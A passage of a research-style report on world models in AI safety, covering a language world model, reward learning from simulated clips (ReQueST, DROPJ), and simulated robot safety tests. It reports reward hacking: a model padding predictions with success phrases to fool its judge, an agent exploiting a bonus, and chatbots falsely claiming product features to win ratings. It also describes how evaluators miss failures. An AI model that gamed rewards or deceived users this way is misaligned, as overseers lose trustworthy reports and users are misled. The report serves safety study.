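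Developers can also collect data where the model is weakest. WAKER, another method in the survey, sends an agent to the environments where it estimates the model's error is largest, and this made agents more robust across environments. It can only target errors that the estimate detects, so it too misses cases where the model is confident but wrong. If the model is weakest at a crowded doorway, collecting more data there also raises the safe exploration problem again.

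The evidence for these methods comes mostly from how well agents perform their tasks. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found few experiments that measured both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen using its predictions. Such experiments would show whether uncertainty estimates prevent accidents.

### Qwen-AgentWorld, a language world model

A world model is easier to train for a software agent than for a warehouse robot, because the software agent's actions and most of their results are already text. A language world model takes the session history and the agent's next action, such as a typed command, and writes out what the computer would return.

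*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, June 2026) presents two such models from the Chinese company Alibaba, trained with more than 10 million recorded trajectories. The trajectories cover seven domains: calls to software tools, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For the last three, the models work with a text description of the screen instead of an image. The trajectories came from public logs, earlier work on agents and the team's own test machines.

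The models first learned to continue the recorded sessions. They then learned to reason about the next result before writing it, using about 7,000 selected examples. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 92,000 trajectories, with 90% of the reward based on an AI judge's scores and 10% on automatic checks.

In the last stage, the model learned to raise its scores by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. This bias would be especially dangerous in a safety tool, which would report success whatever the agent did. The team countered it by using the automatic checks, requiring an exact match wherever the correct output is fully determined, and strictly separating the prediction from the model's other text.

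Some of the data cleaning also removed evidence of failure. The team skipped cycles in which an agent produced garbage, got an error and tried again. For the three screen-based domains, it discarded sessions disrupted by problems such as web errors. This makes sense for learning how computers normally respond, but a supervisor may want to know what an agent's action does when a website is failing.

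What the models learned seems to carry over between domains. The team ran the reinforcement learning stage on terminal data alone, starting from a model with no earlier world-model training. The model's score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminals and from 20.2 to 32.0 on web search. Good coverage may therefore not require examples from every program, although these results provide little evidence about rare events.

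### How AgentWorldBench scores a prediction

To test the models, Zuo and colleagues built AgentWorldBench, a set of 2,170 predictions from sessions in which five leading AI models worked on tasks from nine existing benchmarks. For each one, the world model receives the real session up to some point and the agent's next action, and predicts the result. An AI judge, GPT-5.2, compares the prediction with what the real computer returned and scores it from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

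- Format: does it have the right layout?
- Factuality: are the stated facts correct?
- Consistency: does it fit what happened earlier in the session?
- Realism: does it behave like the real system?
- Quality: is it complete without being too long?

The benchmark averages the five scores and rescales the result to run from 0 to 100. The judge requires an exact match only where the session determines the answer, for example when the agent reads back a file it has just written. Other details, such as the time or the contents of an older file, only have to be plausible.

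The larger Qwen model scored 58.7, up from 54.7 before its world-model training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best of the other models tested, scored 58.3. No model scored above 38 on web search. Factuality was the weakest of the five qualities. In the smaller model's training, format (whether the output looks right) reached most of its final level well before consistency (whether the output fits the earlier session).

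A score of 58.7 doesn't mean that 58.7% of predictions were correct. Three different judges ranked the models in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.92 to 0.99), but some gave consistently higher scores than others. The benchmark is therefore more reliable for ranking models by faithfulness than for determining whether any of them is faithful enough.

It also leaves out most of the errors that matter for safety:

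- Each prediction starts from the real history, so mistakes can't compound as they would in a rollout.
- The model gives one answer instead of a set of probabilities, so the judge can't check calibration. A result that happens once in 1,000 times would appear about twice in the whole benchmark.
- The agents that chose the actions were working in real environments, not searching for actions whose results the model overrates.
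- The score doesn't depend on the stakes. A misquoted price and an overlooked data loss can cost the same number of points.

The benchmark also scores predictions of what the computer displays, which may not include what the action changed. On most Linux systems, a command that deletes the wrong folder prints nothing if it succeeds. A model could correctly predict this blank output without representing the lost files.

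A separate set of automatic checks comes closer to testing for this. Some test whether later output reflects earlier changes, such as whether a file has the contents the agent gave it. The larger Qwen model passed 51% of these in terminal sessions and 57% in software engineering. Others test whether the model predicts an error when an action should fail. The model passed 78% of these in terminal sessions but only 62.5% in software engineering. A supervisor who used it to preview an agent's commands would therefore miss many failures, even in cases the team had chosen because their outcome was predictable.

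### Benchmarks for safety-critical use

Models of the physical world are harder to score, because a video can look convincing and still be wrong. *World Models: The Safety Perspective* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a generated driving scene in which parked cars vanished from one frame to the next. Common measures of video quality are not designed to detect such errors. The Fréchet video distance, one of the most popular, favours sharp individual frames over realistic motion.

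In *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) scored six video-generating models on more specific faults, such as objects that change shape, float or break traffic rules. The average scores ranged from 2.3 to 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is realistic. Every model scored lowest on consistency over time. The judges were AI models, which Baraldi and colleagues consider less reliable than people for this purpose, and the video models are now old. The list of faults is therefore probably more useful today than the scores.

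According to Zhang and colleagues, no benchmark available by July 2026 gave policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. They reviewed newer tests of physical common sense, controllability and usefulness for robots, and concluded that a model could score well on them despite weak physical reasoning. Fei-Fei Li, one of the co-authors, runs a company that builds world models, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

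Wang and colleagues suggest better tests. One is to change only the action and check whether the prediction changes as it should. This would expose a model that predicts the cart will get through no matter what the robot does. They also suggest testing on sites and objects absent from the training data, and reporting results separately for different horizons and for dangerous moments such as near-collisions. Each test needs a trustworthy source of correct answers, which a simulator with the same gaps as the model won't provide.

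Until such methods mature, Zhang and colleagues want regulators to keep requiring rigorous field tests. A test of the cart would need about 3,000 pushes without a tip to show with 95% confidence that the risk of tipping is below 0.001.

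## Asking people to judge simulated behaviour

A world model can predict that a cart will tip onto someone, but not how much that matters. People have to judge that, and a world model lets them do so by watching simulated accidents instead of real ones. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score behaviour that nobody has judged yet. An agent can then plan by using the world model to predict where each plan leads and the reward model to score the result.

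In earlier methods, people labelled what an agent did in its real environment. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) points out that the agent therefore had to reach an unsafe state before anyone could label that state unsafe.

### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which collects labels on simulated behaviour before the agent is deployed. ReQueST uses a generative model of starting states and a dynamics model (a world model in this report's sense). Together they give a probability p(τ) for any trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions.

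The user labels each step of a simulated trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and the designer assigns each label a reward. In one test the rewards were 1, −10 and 0. The reward model predicts the probability of each label, then adds up the rewards weighted by those probabilities. If the predicted probabilities are 80% for good and 10% for unsafe, the predicted reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.2.

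Randomly chosen trajectories would mostly show uneventful behaviour, so ReQueST searches for four kinds that are more useful to label:

- Highest predicted reward. If the reward model wrongly scores some bad behaviour as good, this search tends to find it, and the user can correct the score before an agent exploits it.
- Lowest predicted reward. This adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which are otherwise rare.
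- Greatest uncertainty, measured by how much an ensemble of four reward models disagrees.
- Greatest novelty, meaning trajectories unlike those already labelled.

For each kind, ReQueST looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the trajectory meets the objective and λ sets how realistic it has to be. Suppose the reward model predicts −10 for a cart that tips and 0 for anything else. In a search for the lowest reward, tipping has a J of 10, but its probability of 0.001 costs it 6.9λ. A cart that goes through has a J of 0 and loses only 0.36λ. So the user sees the accident if λ is below about 1.5 and an ordinary delivery if it is higher.

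Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, the agent acts by model-predictive control and uses the reward model to score its simulated plans.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users, programs with access to the correct labels. In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. It started near the goal in training but near the trap in the test. Agents whose labels came only from their own movements in training never learned about the trap and failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

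This test favoured ReQueST because the researchers wrote the dynamics model by hand, each query could jump to any point on the map, and the simulated user knew where the trap was. When the test started from the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

Car Racing was a harder task, a video game seen from above in which a car earns points for reaching new patches of road and should stay off the grass. ReQueST learned the dynamics from images and again outperformed the methods that labelled only real driving. Removing the search for low rewards reduced its performance most. Navigation required λ = 0, which allows impossible trajectories, but in Car Racing such trajectories were hard to interpret and strictly realistic ones worked best.

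### Human feedback in a 3D environment

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent saw a 3D arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall. The researchers trained a world model on these recordings and used it to generate short videos. One contractor then spent a total of ten hours drawing curves, one per video, to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as it came too close to the edge. The first 500 videos showed random behaviour, and another 200 were ones that the current reward model scored as especially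 good or bad.

The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard model-free agent ate all three, but fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training, all of them by contractors making the recordings.

In another version, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks in the arena. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and largely ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because people had seen simulations of an agent approaching the blocks and marked this behaviour as bad.

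An agent trained with ReQueST could still exploit its reward. Rahtz and colleagues had added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple. The agent received it when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply away to trigger the bonus without eating the apple, then turned back and did it again.

The researchers also chose the reward model's settings by checking how well the agent performed in the actual arena. They acknowledge that developers couldn't do this in a dangerous setting.

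### DROPJ

Searching for informative clips takes a lot of computing. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, had people compare pairs of simulated clips instead of scoring single steps, but they still generated the clips by an iterative process. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let a person create the clips by driving inside the simulator. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

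1. Train a world model on recordings of real behaviour. For Car Racing, the researchers recorded 600 drives in the original game, mostly careful but with some deliberate mistakes.
2. Have a person drive in the simulated world with the arrow keys. Ten drives of about 30 seconds were enough, and the driver went onto the grass on purpose in some of them.
3. Show a person pairs of short clips from these drives. For each pair, the person says whether the left clip is safe, whether the right clip is safe and, only if both are, which is better. Train a reward model on the answers.
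4. Deploy the agent with model-predictive control.

Each answer becomes a label μ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the left clip is entirely preferable. With a safety weight of 1 and a default weight of 0.75, the labels are:

| Left clip | Right clip | Preferred clip | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | not asked | 1 |
| unsafe | safe | not asked | 0 |
| unsafe | unsafe | not asked | 0.5 |
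| safe | safe | left | 0.75 |
| safe | safe | right | 0.25 |
| safe | safe | equal | 0.5 |

Suppose the car in the left clip barely moves and the car in the right clip takes a bend neatly. Both are safe and the right one is better, so μ is 0.25. The reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip to get totals R_left and R_right, and turns them into a probability that the left clip is better:

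p = exp(R_left) / (exp(R_left) + exp(R_right))

If the totals start out equal, p is 0.5. Training changes the totals in proportion to the difference between p and μ, initially 0.25, and stops when p reaches 0.25. At that point the right clip's total is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

If the left car had driven onto the grass, μ would be 0. The initial force would be 0.5, twice as strong, and no finite gap between the totals would bring it to zero. With a gap of 3, it would still be about 0.05.

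### Results with real users

The DROPJ car stayed off the grass in its test drives and averaged a return of 2,097 points. A car trained on plain preferences, without the questions about safety, had a return of 2,423 but spent 6.3% of its time on the grass. These figures come from the conference version, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues. A model-free agent with access to the game's true rewards scored about 2,800, but it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

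The DROPJ car slowed down for bends, which explains much of its lower score. Its safety record covers only ten test drives, each on a random track. Even if it never touched the grass in those ten, its chance of leaving the road on the next drive could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

DROPJ needed 500 comparisons, which took a person about 66 minutes, plus five minutes of simulated driving. The best ReQueST model needed 3,675 labels, which took about 102 minutes. The person also had to wait about four hours in total, because the computer took more than three minutes to generate each clip. Neither figure includes the ten hours it took to train the world model.

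Letting a person drive also produced more varied clips, but the evidence that this alone improved the agent's score is weak (p = 0.06 when both methods used the same type of label). The time saved is the clearer benefit.

### What the proof establishes

The DROPJ paper states in Theorem 1 that reward models trained in this way "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". The proof relies on the difference in effect described above. If the safety weight exceeds the default weight, a safety label is further from 0.5, so it has a larger effect on a reward model that is still unsure about the pair.

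This shows that each safety comparison gets more weight early in training, but not that the finished reward model ranks every safe plan above every unsafe one or that the agent will behave safely. Once the reward model predicts the label of a safety pair with 95% confidence, that pair exerts a force of 0.05, less than the 0.25 from an ordinary pair with an uncertain prediction. The overall effect also depends on the number of pairs of each kind. In a set of 600 pairs that two people labelled, 325 involved an unsafe clip and 103 were ordinary comparisons (both people skipped the rest). If the proportions were reversed, the safety comparisons might have much less influence.

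Small preferences can also add up. Suppose the reward model has learned to score crawling 1.1 above stopping, cruising 1.1 above crawling, and driving fast 1.1 above cruising, and to subtract 3 for crossing the grass. At a sharp bend, the planner finds only two options, stopping or cutting across the grass at full speed. Stopping scores 0 and cutting across the grass scores 3.3 − 3 = 0.3, so the car cuts across the grass. A direct comparison of these two options would move the scores in the right direction, but the theorem doesn't require the data to include one.

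The researchers' own results show that the theorem's condition is not enough. They trained the reward model with various weights:

| Default weight | Safety weight | Does the theorem apply? | Average return | Time on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no (plain preferences) | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.75 | 1 | yes | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | yes | 1,332 | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | yes | 1,082 | 21.4% |

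In the last two rows, the safety weight is higher than the default, but the car spent more time on the grass than with plain preferences. This is probably because a label of 0.9 trains the reward model towards a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, while a label of 1 sets no limit on the gap. The benefit therefore seems to depend on giving safety the maximum weight, a condition that isn't in the theorem.

The labels also don't record which clip is more harmful when both are unsafe. In the version with one safety question, a pair of clips showing a cart brushing someone's sleeve and a cart tipping onto someone would get a label of 0.5, as if the two were equally bad. If every available plan is unsafe, these labels give the agent no reason to choose the least harmful one.

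### Several hazards and imperfect labels

Kazantzidis and colleagues also built a harder game with potholes and other cars. The person named the most serious hazard in each pair of clips. Each hazard had its own weight, and small changes in the weights visibly changed how the car drove. When the weight for grass fell from 1 to 0.98 and the others stayed at 1, the car hit no other cars and very few potholes, but drove on the grass more often. Lowering the weights for potholes and cars to 0.98 had the opposite effect.

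The hazards also affected each other. When the researchers lowered only the weight for other cars, the agent hit more potholes too, because collisions knocked it into them. In the simpler game, reducing the default weight to 0.75 had kept the car off the grass. Here it led to fewer collisions but more time on the grass and more potholes. Somebody still has to decide how much of one risk to accept to reduce another, and the weights control this only indirectly.

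More hazards also required more labelling. The game with potholes and cars needed 1,500 comparisons, or nearly four hours at the average labelling speed, partly because the person had to skip more faulty clips.

Wrong labels did the most harm when a pair included an unsafe clip. When the researchers corrupted answers about those pairs, the DROPJ car coped with error rates of up to about 10% but failed beyond 15%. It still almost never touched the grass when they corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. Two careful people disagreed on only 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip, but driving on grass is easy to recognise. People would probably disagree more about whether a cart passed too close to a patient.

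### Judging the picture instead of the event

A person who labels a simulated clip sees only what the world model predicts. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, uses "outcome preservation" for the requirement that a simulated attempt has the same outcome, success or failure, as the real one would have had.

World models often break this requirement by making an agent look more successful than it would really be. In tests with two-armed robots, *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models tended to show a completed task when the robot had failed to grasp the object. When people judged the generated videos, the success rates were wrong by 12.9 percentage points on average. A model trained to follow the robot's actions more faithfully reduced the error to 7.1 points.

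Even a judge who reads a simulated video correctly will get the outcome wrong if the video doesn't match what really happens. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) grades its judge, an AI model, on what each video shows, and separately tests whether the video matches the true outcome. *PiL-World* (2026) has three people judge both the real and the simulated version of each attempt and compares the success rates. This catches a general bias but misses errors that cancel out. If ten failures look like successes in simulation and ten successes look like failures, the two rates are identical even though 20 labels are wrong.

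Suppose the simulator shows a push sending a cart through a doorway when the cart would really tip. The person marks the clip as safe, which is correct for what it shows. Rahtz and colleagues' reward model scores single images, so it would learn only that a cart on the far side of a doorway is fine, which is true. But the planner relies on the same simulator and would still choose the push. DROPJ's reward model also takes the action as an input, so it could also learn that this push is safe, and more labels would only strengthen that mistake.

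Unclear clips are another problem. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to give a neutral score of 0 when a video was too blurry to follow. A plan that produces a blurry video can then score better than one that visibly passes near the edge. In DROPJ, people could skip unclear clips, and both labellers skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, some because the simulator had produced nonsense and others because the behaviour was hard to classify. With either method, unclear clips give the reward model no negative feedback about the situations that the simulator predicts worst.

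The reward model can also rely on superficial appearances. The DROPJ car coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. The reward model had probably learned to favour grey over green.

### Showing people what happens next

Even an accurate clip can mislead if it ends too soon. DROPJ's clips were 20 steps long, so a car could be heading for an obstacle when the clip stopped. The same problem arises when people rate a chatbot's advice before they have acted on it.

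Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with language models that gave shopping advice. A user might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer has it. In standard training, the evaluator rates the conversation immediately, so a model can earn a good rating by falsely claiming that one of the televisions has it. Satisfaction rose during this training, while the real value of the purchases fell below zero.

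In their alternative, the evaluator gives a rating only after a world model has simulated the purchase and what the buyer discovers afterwards. Models trained this way correctly reported that no television met the requirement, and the real value of the purchases rose. A language model acted as the evaluator during training, but human users in a separate study also had better outcomes and were more satisfied.

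Liang and colleagues argue that this works even if the simulated outcomes are partly wrong, as long as the assistant's words can't influence them. The assistant then gains nothing by making people too optimistic. A robot that plans inside a world model lacks this protection, because its planner can exploit the model's errors.

### Hazards the simulator leaves out

People can't label an accident that the simulator never shows. If the world model gives tipping a probability of zero, log p(τ) is minus infinity, and ReQueST's search rejects the accident for any λ above zero. With λ at zero, the search could still propose it, but only among other events to which the model gives zero probability, and the planner would still treat it as impossible.

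Even if the model gives the accident its correct probability of 0.001, the person judging may never see it. In the most realistic setting, ReQueST predicts the average next state after each action, and a one-in-1,000 accident barely changes that average. Nor can the person choose to make a cart tip by chance, the way DROPJ's driver can choose to steer onto the grass. If the person simulates 60 pushes in five minutes, there is only a 6% chance that any of them ends in a tip. Developers would have to make the simulator produce the rare outcome on purpose, so they would need to know that it exists.

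The simulator also has to learn what an accident looks like. Kazantzidis and colleagues say that the recordings should include past failures or controlled versions of them, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain. They describe their training as completely safe, but this excludes the making of the recordings, which in their case included deliberate trips onto the grass.

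Rahtz and colleagues found a partial exception. They removed every recording in which a contractor fell or touched a block, then trained new models and collected new labels. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, because the remaining recordings showed the edge from nearby and people could mark "too close" without seeing a fall.

Some hazards give no such warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe takes an instant. If a cart wobbles visibly before it tips, staff could safely record and label the wobbles, but they would have nothing to label if it looks the same as any other cart until it falls.

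The method also assumes that people recognise danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues consider this reasonable for current tasks but doubt that it will hold for future systems, which may tamper with their own rewards in ways people can't recognise.

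## Testing and training agents inside a world model

A hospital could test whether a robot is safe by having it make 30,000 deliveries and counting the accidents. With a world model, it could simulate those deliveries instead, including ones past crowded doorways where nobody would want to run a real test. It could also train the robot on the simulated deliveries. Both uses depend on simulated deliveries going the way real ones would.

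### How a simulated safety test works

1. Choose starting situations, such as images of doorways with people standing in different places.
2. Run the agent in the model. The agent gets an observation and picks an action, the model predicts the next observation, and the agent responds to that. This is a closed-loop test. (An open-loop test replays a fixed list of actions, so the agent never reacts to the simulation.)
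3. Have people or an AI judge mark each run as a success or a failure, and record accidents separately.
4. Repeat a random sample of the runs in reality, from the same starting situations, and compare the results.

If the robot has an accident with probability p per run, the chance of no accidents in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/N. So if 30,000 simulated runs contain no accidents, the 95% upper confidence limit on the accident rate is about 1 in 10,000.

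That limit applies only to accidents inside the model. If the real and simulated distributions of whole runs are up to 0.05 apart in total variation distance, the real accident rate can be up to 0.05 higher than the simulated one. The 30,000 runs therefore show only that the real rate is below about 0.0501, or 1 in 20. More runs barely help:

| Simulated runs without an accident | Limit inside the model | Real limit if the error is 0.05 | Real limit if the error is 0.001 |
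|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.011 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0501 | 0.0011 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.050001 | 0.001001 |

To support a real limit of 1 in 1,000, the error over a whole run would have to be below about 0.0009. For runs of 50 steps, that is less than 0.00002 per step.

This is the worst case. The real accident rate may be far below 5%, since most of a model's error probably concerns things like shadows and wall colours. But no number of simulated runs can show this.

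The fourth step can correct some of the error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate a robot's real success rate as

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired runs

For example, a robot might succeed in 85% of 10,000 simulated deliveries. In 100 deliveries that staff also run on the real robot, the simulator predicts 88 successes and the robot achieves 75. Subtracting this overestimate of 13 percentage points from 85% gives an estimate of 72%. The method gives a confidence interval that is valid however bad the simulator is, although a bad simulator makes the interval wide.

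This is better than real tests alone only if the paired runs agree often enough. If a robot succeeds half the time, the outcome of a real run has a variance of 0.25. If reality and simulation disagree in 20% of pairs, equally often in each direction, the difference between their outcomes has a variance of 0.2. With unlimited simulation, the hospital would need 20% fewer real runs for the same precision. At 25% disagreement, it would save none. Badithela and colleagues saved 20% to 25% of real trials using a physics simulator, but also describe a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

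This approach doesn't help with accidents that happen by chance. A cart that tips once in 1,000 pushes will almost never tip in both the real and the simulated version of the same run, so the simulated result doesn't predict the real one. If 100 paired runs contain no accidents, the simulator could still miss a real accident in up to 3% of runs.

Simulated tests are more useful for finding accidents than for ruling them out. When a simulated robot has an accident, staff can recreate that specific situation with a dummy. If the real robot hits the dummy, the danger is real, however inaccurate the simulator is on average.

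### Gemini robots in a video model

Google DeepMind used simulation in both ways in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot data. The resulting model takes the current images from four cameras and the robot's next poses, and generates what the cameras will show.

Eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy attempted five tabletop tasks with a two-armed robot, both in the video model and in reality. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some of the instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The video model ranked the policies accurately. Its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower.

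The team then used an image editor to add things to the scenes, and built real copies of the edited scenes for comparison. For the policy that did best in the ordinary scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt its performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, though over only a handful of conditions. The videos also helped explain the failures. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana.

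For the safety tests, an AI critic selected scenes that contained a hazard and where the request alone didn't determine whether the robot would act safely. In one, someone told the robot "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block, and the simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the simulated robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the team recreated both scenes with props, the real robot did the same.

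This is good evidence that a simulated test can find dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't show how much danger remains, because the team reports examples and no count of false alarms or missed hazards. The simulator also made mistakes. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Contact with small objects was difficult to simulate, and eight seconds is too short to show delayed harm.

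### Ranking policies and estimating failure rates

Researchers usually report two measures of how well simulated tests predict real ones. The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation measures how badly the simulator misorders policies. To calculate it, researchers compare each policy with those the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, take the largest difference in real success rate, and average these differences over all the policies. The result is 0 if the simulator ranks every policy correctly.

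A simulator can be perfect on both measures and still be useless for deciding whether a robot is safe enough to use. If three robots injure someone on 1%, 2% and 4% of deliveries, and the simulator predicts 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%, then r is 1 and the rank violation is 0. A hospital could use these predictions to pick the safest of the three robots, but it would underestimate that robot's injury rate by a factor of ten.

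*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes video models as valuable for ranking policies, even though predicted and real success rates don't always match. The direction of the mismatch also varies. DeepMind's simulator made the robots look worse than they were, while both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than in reality. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction without real trials.

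The size of the error can also depend on the policy. In *DreamTrue*, the line fitted to the baseline models' results predicts a success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds, but is almost exactly right for one that always succeeds. The improved model had almost no overall bias (0.4 percentage points), so its remaining errors mostly cancelled out across policies and tasks.

*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model on 381 hours of a robot clearing a table, then used it to test seven policies. In closed-loop tests on the same task, r was 0.984 and the rank violation was 0.022. When the robot had to put the objects in the opposite places, a task absent from the training data, r fell to 0.870 and the rank violation rose to 0.171.

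The correlation may slightly overstate the simulator's accuracy. Tseng and colleagues scored each policy separately on following the instruction, lifting the object and placing it, then pooled the scores. If lifting is easier than placing for every policy, a simulator can achieve some of the correlation just by reproducing that difference.

The model can also infer from a generated video which actions the robot seems to have taken. If these differ too much from the actions the policy chose, the simulation has probably drifted, and the run stops. In a safety test, a stopped run should count as unresolved, not as safe, because simulations may be most likely to fail in the unusual situations where accidents happen. If 1% of 30,000 runs stop early and the rest contain no accidents, the upper limit on the simulated accident rate is about 1 in 100. Counting the stopped runs as safe would lower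 it to about 1 in 10,000.

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), r reached 0.983 across six policies, each tested in the same 90 real sessions. In this open-loop test, the model received the actions each policy had taken and predicted the video, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the policies had to react to simulated images.

High correlations for known policies may also not carry over to new ones. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. World models can misrank even familiar types of policy. In *Compression Forcing* (2026), one of the three world models predicted a higher success rate for an early version of a policy than for the fully trained version, which performed better in reality.

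### Failing for the wrong reasons

A safety team needs to know how a robot fails as well as how often. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with a reference, a conventional physics simulator of a two-armed robot. They ran five policies on 20 tasks, 50 times each. They ran the reference twice to measure how much the results would change by chance alone.

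| Measure | Reference run twice | Seven world models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.942 | −0.307 to 0.597 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points |
| Correlation of where in the task policies fail | 0.903 | −0.123 to 0.095 |

The success-rate correlations are much lower than in the other studies, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues calculated them within each task, and three of the five policies were the same model trained on different amounts of data. Policies this similar are harder to tell apart than a good policy and a bad one, but developers have to make such comparisons when they check whether an update has made a robot less safe.

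Policies often failed at a different step in the world models than in the reference runs. In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of reference runs and failed to place it in 16%. In one world model, these figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on that model would try to fix how the robot places the block, when the main problem is how it grasps it.

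The models were also poor at predicting when a small change would make a policy fail. In one example, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such changes, the models underestimated the effect in 95% of cases. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, since testers want to know how far conditions can change before a robot stops being reliable.

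Other studies confirm the bias towards success that *DreamTrue* found. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generates a convincing video of the robot lifting it. The likely cause is training data that consists mostly of successes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the bias with 484 action sequences that they had confirmed would fail. After further training on the official data, the model they studied still gave 80% of these sequences a value above 0.5, its midpoint between failure and success. It ranked a success above a failure only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

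The remedy is to take a recording of a success, change the actions (for example, by loosening the grip or letting go early), run the changed version, and train on the results. The training data then includes different actions leading to different outcomes from the same starting point. The share of failures with values above 0.5 fell to 30%, and the model ranked successes above failures 74% of the time. On a physical robot arm, the share of failures that the model predicted would look like successes fell from 90% to 33%.

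Making a model more pessimistic isn't enough. On another set of tasks, only 2.5% of failures got values above 0.5, but almost no successes did either. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting false alarms together with missed failures. A simulator that predicts an accident on every delivery misses no accidents, but the hospital can't use it to choose between robots.

An AI judge can add to the bias. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the judge caught examples of simulated objects disintegrating when the robot touched them, but it generally gave more lenient scores than people did.

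### Evaluators that share the agent's mistakes

A test gives less information if the evaluator is likely to make the same mistakes as the agent. Wang and colleagues say that the value of evidence from a world model depends partly on whether the model is independent enough of the system it evaluates. Shared data or representations can make the model and the agent fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

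If a robot fails to notice glass doors in 1% of buildings, and the simulator leaves them out in an unrelated 1%, the test will miss the robot's failure in 1 building in 10,000. If both learned from the same recordings and miss the same doors, the test will miss it in 1 building in 100. The test would then catch none of the robot's failures with glass doors, even though the robot and simulator are each right about them in 99% of buildings.

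In an extreme case, a robot trains in a world model where carts never tip and then takes its safety test in the same model. It will pass however recklessly it pushes the carts, and it would probably also pass in a second model trained on the same log.

DeepMind's safety tests may have a milder version of this problem. A Gemini model edited the images, another Gemini model selected the hazardous scenes, and the policies were Gemini Robotics models. If Gemini models tend to miss some type of hazard, the robot may mishandle it and the model selecting scenes may discard the ones that would reveal this. People scored the runs, which helps, but they saw only runs in the selected scenes.

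Some systems use one network both to choose actions and to predict their results, so correcting its predictions can also change how it acts. Xu and colleagues trained such a network on failures to improve its predictions. One version became better at telling successes from failures, but it opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Longer training raised this to 26.

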